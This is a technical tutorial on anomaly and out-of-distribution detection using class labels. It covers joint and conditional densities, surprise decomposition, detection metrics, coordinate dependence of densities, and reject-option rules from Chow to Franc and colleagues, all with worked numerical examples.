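# Class labels in anomaly detection: modelling inputs and labels jointly

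## What class labels add to a model of normal data

Anomaly detection means finding observations unlike the rest, such as a fraudulent card payment or a cracked component on a production line. Examples of anomalies are usually scarce, and new ones may not resemble those already seen. The standard approach therefore learns a model of normal data only and flags whatever fits that model badly. Normal data often come with extra information, such as class labels that mark each picture in a set of ordinary animal photographs as a cat, dog or horse. With these labels, a model can describe how inputs and classes occur together, as well as which inputs occur.

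### Anomalies as points of low density

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, start from an informal definition: an anomaly is an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. They then make it precise with probability theory. The concept of normality is the distribution that normal data follow, with a density p(x) at every possible input x. An input deviates considerably if its density is no higher than some threshold τ. The set of anomalies is then

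A = {x : p(x) ≤ τ},

where τ is low enough that normal observations rarely land in A.

This definition is only useful if normal data fill a small part of the space of possible inputs. Ruff and colleagues state this as the concentration assumption that, for some τ, the region where p(x) exceeds τ is non-empty and small in volume. The assumption does not require anomalies to be concentrated or normal data to have a hard boundary. For example, the standard Gaussian distribution has positive density at every real number, yet about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

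To set the threshold, one picks the share α of normal data that the detector may wrongly flag, then finds the smallest region that holds the remaining 1 − α. For the Gaussian with α = 0.05, that region is the interval just given. A larger α catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms, so it suits medical diagnosis, where missing an anomaly is serious, better than it suits monitoring a large data stream. Many detectors return a score, commonly −log p(x), instead of a yes-or-no answer. This score rises as the density falls.

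*Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (Dietterich, 2021), a set of lecture slides, defines an anomaly slightly differently, as a point that comes from a different process than the normal data. The two definitions can give different results. If cats are normal, a dog comes from a different process, while a cat of a very rare breed comes from the same process but is improbable. A density threshold flags both, so low density is evidence, but not proof, that a point comes from a different process.

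### Two meanings of "label"

Some datasets label examples as normal or anomalous. A bank might have a few confirmed frauds among millions of unexamined payments, and those labels give a detector some idea of what anomalies look like. A class label instead places a normal example in one of K categories, so a photograph labelled "cat" is as normal as one labelled "dog". Ruff and colleagues warn against confusing the two kinds of label, since papers in both traditions write the label as y. From here on, y means the class.

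Standard anomaly detection does not distinguish between classes of normal data, even where they exist. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a detector for things that are not hot dogs. French and American hot dogs both count as normal, and the detector does not need to tell them apart.

### The distributions in a table of counts

Suppose a veterinary hospital has records of 1,000 animals, and the only input is the animal's weight. The counts are invented.

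| Weight (x) | Cat | Dog | Horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 kg | 380 | 120 | 0 | 500 |
| 10 to 60 kg | 10 | 270 | 20 | 300 |
| Over 60 kg | 0 | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 390 | 400 | 210 | 1,000 |

Each inner cell, divided by 1,000, gives a value of the joint distribution p(x,y). For a cat under 10 kg this is 0.38. The row totals give the input marginal p(x), the distribution of weights with labels ignored, and the column totals give the class frequencies p(y). Reading along a row gives the posterior p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input: an animal under 10 kg is a cat with probability 380/500 = 0.76. Reading down a column gives the class-conditional density p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within one class: a cat weighs under 10 kg with probability 380/390, or about 0.974. (For continuous inputs, densities replace the proportions.)

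The joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y).

For the small cats, 0.76 × 0.50 and 0.974 × 0.39 both come to 0.38.

Summing the joint distribution over the classes gives the marginal distribution of the inputs, so a joint model contains everything that a model of inputs contains. A model of inputs alone does not determine the joint distribution. The middle row of weights covers 30% of the animals and the first column, "cat", covers 39%, but only 1% of the animals fall in both, so an ordinary weight can be improbable in combination with the label "cat".

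The first factorisation also shows that an ordinary classifier leaves out p(x). Suppose a four-tonne elephant arrives at the hospital. If weights are measured on a fine enough scale, p(x) at four tonnes is practically zero. A classifier fitted to these records still has to divide a total probability of one among cat, dog and horse, and it will very likely give nearly all of it to horse. The posterior only compares the classes with each other, so it doesn't indicate whether the input is usual. This is why Dietterich says that classification models p(y|x), while anomaly detection needs either p(x) or p(x|y) for each class.

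### Classifying and refusing to classify

Three tasks combine classification with some form of anomaly detection. In all of them, the training data are labelled pairs (x₁,y₁), …, (xₙ,yₙ), and the system must either assign an input to one of the K classes or leave it unclassified.

The oldest is classification with a reject option. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe such a system as a predictor, which proposes a class, and a rejector, which accepts or rejects the proposal. The classic reason for rejection is ambiguity. In the table, cats and small dogs overlap below 10 kg, and more weighings will not separate them because weight alone does not determine the species. Ambiguity can also come from the model, for example when it uses a straight line to approximate a curved boundary between classes. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish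 ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike anything in the training data.

An error in this task is a wrong class assigned to an input that the system accepted. A refusal is not an error, but it typically takes up the time of the person who handles the input instead. Refusals must also be penalized, because a system could otherwise avoid all errors by refusing every input. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show the trade-off, which is to plot the error rate against the rejection rate. Once the penalties for errors and refusals are fixed, C. K. Chow's rule determines which inputs to refuse.

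Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection does not assume that test inputs resemble the training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) formalises the problem. Most test inputs may still be in-distribution (ID), meaning drawn from the training distribution, but an unknown fraction comes from another distribution, whose labels lie outside the K known classes. The system must output the correct class for an ID input and the single label "OOD" for any other input. It can fail by confusing two known classes, rejecting an ID input, or assigning a known class to an OOD input.

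Open set recognition has the same outputs and the same errors, but its foreign inputs belong to classes absent from training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual experiment, which trains on K of a dataset's N classes and tests on all N. Dietterich illustrates the difference from OOD detection with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An open set experiment trains on the digits 1 to 5 and tests on all ten. An OOD experiment trains on MNIST and mixes in pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST at test time.

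Yang and colleagues regard OOD detection and open set recognition as the same underlying problem, customarily tested in different ways. Dietterich, however, finds OOD detection usually easier, because its tests use two separately collected datasets that differ in their overall image statistics, whereas unseen classes within one dataset look much like the seen ones. He also considers open set recognition far closer to real use. His example is a system that assesses the health of streams by counting their insects. It recognised 54 classes with an accuracy of about 90%, but the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and field samples also contain leaves and small stones. A simple estimate in 2011 put the error rate for telling new classes from the 54 known ones at 20%, and Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until someone solved that problem.

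A blurred photograph of a dog may have low density p(x) under a distribution of sharp photographs, but most users would still want the answer "dog". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of out-of-distribution detectors, therefore counts such images as in-distribution. So in practice "out-of-distribution" often means "outside the known classes", which is not quite the same as having a low p(x). Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might reject any departure from its training data.

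### Normality as a joint distribution

In their review, Ruff and colleagues observe that class labels are available in rejection, OOD detection and open set recognition, but not in standard anomaly detection. These labels reveal part of the structure of the normal data, so the law of normality can be a joint distribution over inputs and labels instead of a distribution over inputs alone. According to the review, methods for all three tasks use this structure.

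Methods that use class labels differ in how much of the joint distribution p(x, y) they estimate. A plain classifier estimates only p(y|x). A method that fits a separate density to each class estimates p(x|y), which gives the whole joint distribution when multiplied by the class frequencies.

Evaluating p(x,y) at test time requires a label y. In the formal setting of Fang and colleagues, the training data are pairs of inputs and labels, but test inputs arrive without labels. The label used for scoring may be on record, as in a dataset being checked for mistakes, or it may be the label ŷ predicted by a classifier. A method may also combine all K classes, for instance by summing p(x,y) over y, which gives p(x). In that case labels can improve the estimate of the marginal, but they do not change what counts as an anomaly. Only a score that uses a particular label can detect a mismatch between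 that label and the input.

Even with class labels, a detector cannot tell for certain where an input came from if both the normal distribution and a foreign one can produce it. Fang and colleagues study algorithms trained with class labels and prove that none can learn OOD detection for all possible distributions when such overlap may occur. They also prove impossibility results for some cases without overlap. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, although detection is learnable under more restrictive conditions.

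### What a neural classifier computes

Most of the detectors built for these tasks start from a neural network trained to classify. The network first turns the input into a vector of features, z, usually the values at its second-to-last layer. The last layer multiplies the features by a vector of weights for each class and so obtains one raw score per class, the logit ℓₖ = wₖ·z. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

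p(y = k | x) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

Softmax converts logits of 5, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Because the exponential grows so fast, a moderate lead in the logits can produce a probability close to 1.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed how misleading these probabilities can be. They fed random Gaussian noise to an MNIST digit classifier, and on average it gave its predicted digit a probability of 91%. But real digits tended to receive even higher values, so the largest softmax probability ranked them above noise fairly well despite being a poor measure of confidence. It became the standard baseline for OOD detection.

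### Measuring detectors

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal example, with ties counted as one half. If two normal examples score 0.1 and 0.4 and two anomalies score 0.3 and 0.9, the anomaly has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained 90% when separating digits from Gaussian noise.

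AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a working system needs one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs, so lower is better. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) both use this convention. Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and it is not comparable with the first measure. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as long as the scores are reversed when the classes are swapped.

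Neither measure depends on how common anomalies are, so both can make a detector look better than it is when anomalies are rare. For example, if a detector with an FPR95 of 30% receives 10,000 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs, at that threshold it rejects 7 of the OOD inputs and 500 of the ID inputs. Only about one in 70 rejected inputs is OOD.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of OOD data. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far OOD inputs clearly differ from it. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a network trained on it, Zhang and colleagues take near OOD images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show distinct objects, and use digits, textures and scenes as far OOD images. Similarity of meaning is harder to judge for the thousand varied classes of ImageNet-1K, so there they group datasets by how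 hard their images are to detect. This makes iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, far OOD. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), which classifies by similarity of meaning, lists the same dataset as near OOD. A claim that a method does well on near OOD data is therefore hard to interpret without the names of the datasets.

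## How an input can be normal alone and anomalous with its label

Fire hydrants and mailboxes are both common on North American streets, but a hydrant on top of a mailbox would be very odd. Williams (2023) uses this example in *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding* to show that an anomaly can consist of ordinary parts. An input and its class label can likewise be ordinary separately but anomalous together, like the medium weight and the label "cat" in the veterinary hospital's records.

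### Splitting the surprise of a pair

A detector that models inputs alone can score them by −log p(x). The corresponding score for a pair is −log p(x,y). Since p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x), taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log p(x,y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x).

Such a negative logarithm is usually called surprise. The input term, −log p(x), is large when the input is rare, and the label term, −log p(y|x), is large when the label does not fit the input. A pair can therefore be surprising because of its input, its label or both. The label term is never negative, because the probability p(y|x) cannot exceed 1.

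With natural logarithms the unit of surprise is the nat, and each extra nat means that the density is lower by a factor of about 2.7. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and Williams explains that the best possible code for compressing data uses −log₂ p(x) bits for x, so rare data get long codes. A pair can be encoded as the input followed by the label. If the input already makes the class clear, the matching label adds almost no bits, but a label that contradicts the input adds many.

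### Four pairs from two Gaussian classes

Suppose there are two equally likely classes and the input is a single number. Inputs in class 1 follow N(0,1), the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and inputs in class 2 follow N(4,1). At x = 0 the joint densities are

p(0, class 1) = 0.5 × 0.3989 ≈ 0.20

p(0, class 2) = 0.5 × 0.000134 ≈ 0.000067.

Their sum, the marginal density p(x), is also about 0.20, which is close to its maximum, so 0 is a normal input by itself. But the joint density of (0, class 2) is about 3,000 times lower than that of (0, class 1), and a detector that uses only the input cannot distinguish the two pairs.

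The table gives the surprise in nats and includes two more inputs. The point x = 2 lies halfway between the classes, and x = 10 lies six standard deviations beyond the mean of class 2.

| Pair | Input term | Label term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, class 1 | 1.61 | 0.0003 | 1.61 |
| x = 0, class 2 | 1.61 | 8.00 | 9.61 |
| x = 2, either class | 2.92 | 0.69 | 3.61 |
| x = 10, class 2 | 19.61 | 0.00 | 19.61 |

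At x = 2 each class has a posterior of one half, so both labels fit moderately well. At x = 10 the input is extremely rare, but class 2 has a posterior of almost exactly 1 because it is so much closer than class 1. If the label there were class 1 instead, both terms would be large, at 19.6 nats for the input and 32 nats for the label.

As with the elephant at the veterinary hospital, the posterior doesn't show that x = 10 is unusual. Its entropy, which is the average label term over labels drawn from the posterior, is 0.69 nats at x = 2 and practically zero at x = 10. A detector that flagged high entropy would rank the outlier as the least anomalous input in the table. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the same problem in neural networks, where the entropy of the softmax probabilities is high only along the boundary between classes. One of its tests measures how well a detector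 can distinguish Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes ambiguous ones, from the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. Entropy reached an AUROC of only about 84% with each of three models, and its values for clothing overlapped strongly with those for ambiguous digits.

Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2020), in *Class maps for visualizing classification results*, propose a plot that separates all four cases. One axis shows the posterior of the given label's best rival, divided by the sum of the two labels' posteriors. The other shows the example's "farness", the share of the given class that lies no further from the class than the example does. For the pair (0, class 2), both values are above 0.99. For (10, class 2), the farness is close to 1 but the rival's share is close to 0. The plot also marks examples that are far from every class. It would mark x = 10 but not x = 0,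 which is at the centre of class 1.

On the MNIST digits, with a classifier that fits one Gaussian distribution to each class, this plot showed that some flat zeroes in thick pen strokes were far from all ten classes, although the classifier still classified them as zeroes. These are real counterparts of x = 10 with the right label. Other images resembled (0, class 2), according to the classifier. It assigned 306 of the 6,742 ones to other digits, including 104 to the digit 2. Most of these 104 were genuine ones with a horizontal line at the bottom, a style that the fitted Gaussian did not capture. So a low p(y|x) can indicate a fault in the model or in the label.

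### Why a model's own best label adds little

In the table, the label comes from outside the model. Many detectors receive no label at test time and instead use the class with the highest joint density, max p(x,y) over y. The K joint densities at x add up to p(x), so the largest of them is at least their average, p(x)/K, and at most p(x). Taking negative logarithms gives

−log p(x) ≤ −log max p(x,y) ≤ −log p(x) + log K.

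For K classes, the most probable label under the model can therefore add at most log K to the surprise of the input. This limit is 0.69 nats for two classes, 2.3 for ten and 6.9 for 1,000.

The limit of 6.9 nats and the 8 nats that the wrong label adds at x = 0 have different causes. The best label adds the full log K only if all K classes are equally probable given the input, as both classes are at x = 2. So this score penalises ambiguity a little and otherwise follows p(x). It cannot detect a mismatch at x = 0, because the best label there is class 1, so the surprise stays at 1.61.

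No such limit applies to a label from another source. If the mean of class 2 were 10 instead of 4, that label would add 50 nats at x = 0. A detector can therefore find a strongly anomalous pair with a normal input only if its own model did not choose the label. The label may come from a record, where someone may have entered it wrongly, or from a separate classifier, whose prediction an attacker may have changed by altering the image.

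### Joint and conditional anomalies

*MCODE* (Hong and Hauskrecht, 2015) distinguishes input-label pairs that are outliers because p(x,y) is low from conditional outliers, for which p(y|x) is low. A correct diagnosis of a rare disease has a low joint probability, but it fits the patient's symptoms, so someone searching hospital records for wrong diagnoses would not want to flag it. Conversely, a modern painting in an image database might have a tag that is common across the database but wrong for that picture, an error that shows only when the tag is compared with the image.

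In the two-class example, suppose a marginal detector uses p(x), a joint detector uses p(x,y) and a conditional detector uses p(y|x), each with a threshold that flags 1% of normal pairs. The marginal detector accepts any input between about −2.33 and 6.33, whatever its label. The joint detector accepts a pair if the input is within 2.58 of the labelled class's mean. The conditional detector accepts a pair if the label's posterior probability is above about 0.21.

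The marginal, conditional and joint detectors all accept x = 2 with either label. Only the marginal detector misses (0, class 2), and only the conditional detector misses (10, class 2), so the joint detector catches both kinds of anomaly. However, it is slightly less sensitive to unusual inputs than the marginal detector. It accepts x = −2.5 with class 1, which the marginal detector flags, because some of its 1% of false alarms go to pairs with badly fitting labels.

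The better definition depends on whether a rare input is itself of interest. In *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025) consider doctors who want to know whether a patient's aorta is too wide. The normal width depends on age, sex, height and weight, but the doctors do not want an alarm merely because a patient is overweight. The researchers also simulated girls' heights from published growth curves, with many more young girls than older ones in the training data. Detectors that fitted the joint distribution of height and age missed girls who were too tall or too short for their age, and flagged girls who were unusual only because their age was rare in the data.

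This kind of work is usually called contextual anomaly detection. It splits the variables into a context and a behaviour, and looks for behaviour that is unlikely in its context. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in the Antarctic. *Flow-CAD* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to tables in which the behaviour consists of several measurements, such as a plant's pressure and temperature in a given operating mode. Conditional anomalies, in the sense used here, are the special case where the context is the input x and the behaviour is a single class label y.

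Hong and Hauskrecht tested the difference on six datasets of texts, images, videos, medical records and genes. Each example in these datasets has between 27 and 374 yes-or-no labels instead of one class. They flipped 0.5% of the labels at random and compared how well different methods found the affected examples. A one-class support vector machine, a standard detector that learns a boundary around normal data, received the input and labels joined into one vector. Its AUROC ranged from 51% to 85%. Scoring each example by 1 − p(y|x) gave 83% to 99%.

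This comparison favours conditional methods because all the planted anomalies were wrong labels rather than strange inputs. One joint method, the local outlier factor, also did very well, with an AUROC of 100% on three of the datasets. It compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, which Hong and Hauskrecht suggest comes close to conditioning on the input.

Conditional scores can be unreliable at inputs like x = 10 because they depend on assumptions about the tails of each class. The posterior of class 2 is almost 1 there only because both classes have the same variance. If class 1 had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, its density at x = 10 would be about 85,000 times that of class 2, and the label "class 2" would be a severe conditional anomaly. If a training set has hardly any points near 10, it cannot be used to determine which assumption is right.

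Valko, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions*, call such inputs isolated points and argue that a conditional detector should not flag them, whatever their label. Their method links similar examples in a graph and spreads the labels +1 and −1 along the links. The anomaly score is the distance between an example's recorded label and the label inferred from the graph. To deal with isolated points, they add an extra node labelled 0 and link it weakly to every example. An isolated example has almost no other links, so the extra node pulls its inferred label towards 0, and the recorded label no longer appears to contradict strong evidence. Bindini and colleagues instead attach an interval to each score. The interval is wide where the training data contain few similar contexts, and the detector can then abstain.

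### When variation between inputs hides a wrong label

In the two-class example, the joint detector easily catches (0, class 2), but this becomes much harder when the input has many dimensions. Suppose each example also contains 1,000 further numbers, all independent and distributed as N(0,1) in both classes. These numbers carry no information about the class, so the label term at x = 0 is still 8 nats for class 2. But the input term now varies between normal examples with a standard deviation of about 22 nats. A wrong label therefore raises the total by only about a third of a standard deviation, and many correctly labelled examples have a higher total. The conditional score is unaffected because the extra numbers cancel out of p(y|x).

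Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, found this effect in models of images and their classes. With ten classes, the correct one has a posterior of at least 0.99999 if the image's log density under it is about 14 nats higher than under every other class (6 in the paper, which uses base-10 logarithms). The surprise of an image can be thousands of nats. For each test image, they measured the gap between the likelihood under the correct class and under the most probable wrong class. This gap was much smaller than the variation between images, so a wrongly labelled image did not look like an outlier under the joint distribution, even when the model classified it correctly and with confidence.

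The same imbalance affects training. A model that ignores the class and gives each of K classes the probability 1/K has an average label term of log K. With ten classes, learning the labels perfectly can therefore improve the model's fit by at most 2.3 nats per image, a tiny fraction of the nats needed to describe the image. Fetaya and colleagues suggest that this is why models trained to maximise p(x,y) can describe images well but classify them poorly. Both results are reasons to inspect the two terms separately as well as their sum.

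### Densities depend on coordinates, posteriors do not

The input term has a further problem, which remains even if the model is perfect. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a density depends on how one chooses to write down the input. Suppose a smooth, invertible function f turns x into z = f(x). No information is lost, but the density becomes

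p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|,

where f′ is the derivative of f. (In several dimensions, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant takes its place.) Where f squeezes points together, the density rises, and where it spreads them apart, the density falls.

Changing weights from kilograms to grams divides every density by 1,000, which changes the threshold but not the ranking. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) notes that the ranking stays the same under any linear change of this kind. A non-linear change, such as taking the logarithm of the weight, rescales inputs by different amounts and can reorder them.

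The function f does not depend on the class, so at a given input it rescales p(x), p(x|y) and p(x,y) by the same factor, which cancels in any ratio of these densities. The posterior p(y|x) = p(x,y)/p(x) therefore stays the same, and so does p(x|y)/p(x), which is the posterior divided by the class frequency p(y).

Replacing each input x with u, the share of all inputs that lie below x, makes every input equally normal. The value of u is 0.25 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = 2 and just under 1 at x = 10. The function that maps x to u is the cumulative distribution function of the inputs, and its derivative is p(x). The density of u is p(x) divided by that derivative, so it equals 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. A marginal detector applied to u cannot single out x = 10 or any other input, even though u identifies each input as well as x does.

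The labels still matter in the new coordinates, because the joint density p(u,y) is p(x,y)/p(x), which is the posterior p(y|x). The input term becomes zero in every row of the table, so the total equals the label term. The pair (0, class 2) keeps its label term of 8 nats and is now the most surprising, while (10, class 2) drops from 19.61 nats to almost zero and becomes the least surprising. A joint detector in these coordinates is exactly a conditional detector, so the distinction between joint and conditional anomalies depends on the choice of coordinates.

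Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, for a strictly positive density, one can choose coordinates in which the density of each point matches almost any chosen set of positive scores. They conclude that one can infer nothing definite about an input from its low density without a reason to prefer the coordinates. They also build an image from mostly black pixels and a few white ones. The white pixels look anomalous to a viewer, but their density is as high as that of the black pixels because they occupy a much smaller range of colour values. Density scoring picks out a dark grey as anomalous instead.

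Kasieczka and colleagues, who search for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider, measured how a change of coordinates affects trained detectors. Their artificial background data follow N(0,1) in each of two dimensions, and the signal follows N(1,1). An autoencoder, which flags inputs that it reconstructs badly, and a normalizing flow, which estimates the density, both did reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed after the cumulative distribution function was used to make the background uniform. Under another transformation, tanh(x + 2), they tended to discard the signal and keep the background. A classifier trained to tell pure background from a mixture with 10% signal performed equally well in all three coordinate systems, because its output estimates a ratio of densities.

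These transformations are deliberately extreme. Kasieczka and colleagues found smaller but still noticeable effects with realistic measurements from particle collisions. There are also good reasons to measure animals in kilograms, and a density on that scale may work well. The choice of input representation, including the features that a network computes, is an assumption about what should count as unusual.

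The posterior avoids this assumption only because it does not measure rarity. Le Lan and Dinh discuss measuring rarity independently of coordinates by dividing p(x) by a second density that describes where anomalies might come from. If anomalies in the two-class example were uniform between −20 and 20, with a density of 0.025, the ratio would be about 8 at x = 0 and about 0.0000001 at x = 10. Any change of coordinates rescales both densities equally, so these ratios stay the same. However, this method requires guessing the distribution of anomalies in advance. Plain density scoring also requires such a guess, since it amounts to assuming that anomalies are uniform in whatever coordinates the data use.

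Categorical inputs have probabilities instead of densities, and re-expressing the inputs does not change those probabilities. But the probabilities do depend on the choice of categories. In the veterinary table, half of the animals weigh under 10 kg. If the hospital split that row into ten 1 kg rows, each would hold 50 animals on average, and a small cat would look rarer than a horse over 60 kg.

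## The optimal rule for refusing to classify

The best rule for when a classifier should refuse an input depends on how bad errors and refusals are, and on whether all test inputs come from the training distribution. In 1970, C. K. Chow solved the case where they all do.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong class costs 1, a correct class costs nothing and a refusal costs ε₁. If the system classifies an input x, it should choose the class with the highest posterior, ŷ. Its expected cost is then the probability that ŷ is wrong, 1 − p(ŷ|x). Choosing the cheaper option at every input also minimises the total cost, so the system should refuse when

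1 − p(ŷ|x) > ε₁.

Suppose the veterinary hospital counts a refusal as 0.2 of an error. An animal under 10 kg is most likely a cat, but that answer is wrong with probability 0.24, which is above 0.2, so the system should refuse. The best answers for the two heavier groups, "dog" and "horse", are wrong with probability 0.10 and 0.05, so the system should give them. Without refusals, it would misclassify 160 of the 1,000 animals. With Chow's rule, it refuses 500 and misclassifies 40 of the other 500, which lowers the total loss from 160 to 40 + 0.2 × 500 = 140.

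The rule also works when some errors cost more than others. The expected loss of the best answer, r(x), then replaces 1 − p(ŷ|x).

### Ambiguity and distance

Chow's rule uses only the posterior, so it accepts the four-tonne elephant as a horse. In the earlier example of two equally likely classes, distributed as N(0,1) and N(4,1), it also accepts x = 10. The rule is optimal under its assumption that every input comes from one of the known classes, but an input as extreme as x = 10 casts doubt on that assumption.

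In 1993 B. Dubuisson and M. Masson added a second test, distance rejection, which rejects x if the density p(x) is below a threshold, even if the class seems clear. In the two-class example, this test is the marginal detector described earlier, and it rejects x = 10. Chow's original test is often called ambiguity rejection to distinguish it from this one.

A system with both tests has two thresholds, and Chow's costs determine only one of them. The density test also depends on the coordinates chosen for the input (see the previous section). Modelling the distribution of foreign inputs and assigning a cost to classifying them solves both problems.

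### Adding foreign inputs and their costs

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, assume that a test input is out-of-distribution (OOD) with probability π and in-distribution (ID) otherwise. OOD inputs have density p_O(x), and ID inputs and their labels have the joint density p_I(x,y). The loss for refusing an ID input is ε₁, as before. For an OOD input, the loss is ε₂ if the model classifies it and ε₃ if the model refuses, where ε₃ is smaller than ε₂ and may be zero.

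The optimal rule again follows from comparing the two options at each x. Up to a common factor, their expected costs are

classify: (1 − π) p_I(x) r(x) + π p_O(x) ε₂

refuse: (1 − π) p_I(x) ε₁ + π p_O(x) ε₃.

Dividing by (1 − π) p_I(x) and rearranging shows that the system should classify when

r(x) + c · p_O(x)/p_I(x) ≤ ε₁, where c = (ε₂ − ε₃) π/(1 − π).

The first term is the expected loss from Chow's rule. The second is the likelihood ratio of OOD to ID data, weighted by a constant c that grows with the proportion of OOD inputs and with the extra loss from classifying one. OOD data affect only the decision to refuse, so the best class for an accepted input is the same as before.

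This ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike a single density. It also makes "far from the data" precise. An input is suspicious if it is much more probable under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution, relative to the costs.

### The rule as a test of the joint density

If every wrong class costs 1, then r(x) = 1 − p_I(ŷ|x). Multiplying the rule by p_I(x) and rearranging gives an equivalent condition for accepting x:

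p_I(x,ŷ) ≥ (1 − ε₁) p_I(x) + c · p_O(x).

The left side is the joint density of the input and its predicted label, and the right side is a threshold that varies with x. With no OOD data, c is zero and the condition becomes p_I(ŷ|x) ≥ 1 − ε₁, which is Chow's rule. With ε₁ = 1, the first term on the right disappears, and the rule compares the joint density with the weighted background density p_O(x).

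When ε₁ = 1, refusing an ID input carries the same penalty as misclassifying it. Accepting an ID input therefore reduces the penalty only when the predicted label ŷ is correct, and p_I(x,ŷ) is the density at x of ID inputs whose true label is ŷ. If two classes are equally probable at x, only half of the ID density there counts in favour of acceptance.

The table applies the rule to the two-class example. The OOD density is uniform between −20 and 20, so p_O(x) = 0.025. One test input in ten is OOD, and classifying it has a loss of 1 while refusing it has no loss, so c = 1/9. The first two rules use ε₁ = 0.2. Each entry under a rule is the threshold that p_I(x,ŷ) must reach.

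| Input | p_I(x,ŷ) | Chow's rule (c = 0) | Full rule | Full rule with ε₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.1995 | 0.1596: accept | 0.1624: accept | 0.0028: accept |
| x = 2 | 0.0270 | 0.0432: refuse | 0.0460: refuse | 0.0028: accept |
| x = 10 | 0.0000000030 | 0.0000000024: accept | 0.0028: refuse | 0.0028: refuse |

Only the full rule with ε₁ = 0.2 refuses both the ambiguous input and the outlier. It also differs from using two separate thresholds, because it adds the two kinds of doubt together. At x = 1.6 the expected loss is 0.168 and the weighted likelihood ratio is 0.042. Each is below the refusal cost of 0.2, but their sum is 0.210, so the rule refuses.

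Because ŷ is the model's own best label, the earlier limit on how much such a label can add also applies here. With ε₁ = 1, replacing the joint density with the marginal density would change the comparison with the background by a factor of at most K, the number of classes.

### Two scores instead of one

Costs can be hard to specify, especially when errors and refusals have different units. Franc, Prusa and Paplham therefore also consider a user who wants the lowest error rate on accepted ID inputs while accepting at least a given share of ID inputs and at most a given share of OOD inputs. In another version, the user sets a minimum for the proportion of accepted inputs that are ID. They prove that a score of the form

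s(x) = r(x) + μ · p_O(x)/p_I(x)

is optimal in every version, though the weight μ and the threshold differ. For discrete inputs, the system may have to choose at random when the score equals the threshold.

Most OOD detectors output a single score and let the user choose only the threshold. To show the drawback of using a single score, Franc and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional problem with known distributions. The three ID classes follow N(−1,1), N(1,1) and N(3,1), and the OOD inputs follow a narrow Gaussian centred at 3, the mean of the third class. They required each method to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The table gives each method's selective risk, which is the error rate on accepted ID inputs, and its AUROC for separating ID from OOD inputs.

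| Score | Selective risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio only | 0.157 | 0.88 |
| r(x) + 0.2 × ratio | 0.143 | 0.86 |
| r(x) only | cannot meet the limits | 0.76 |
| Both scores, with μ chosen freely | 0.133 | 0.88 |

The expected loss alone fails because the OOD inputs lie where the classifier confidently predicts the third class. The likelihood ratio alone separates ID from OOD inputs as well as possible, but has the highest selective risk of the methods that meet the limits. AUROC does not measure classification errors, so a ranking by AUROC would place the likelihood ratio above the 0.2 mixture even though the likelihood ratio has a higher selective risk.

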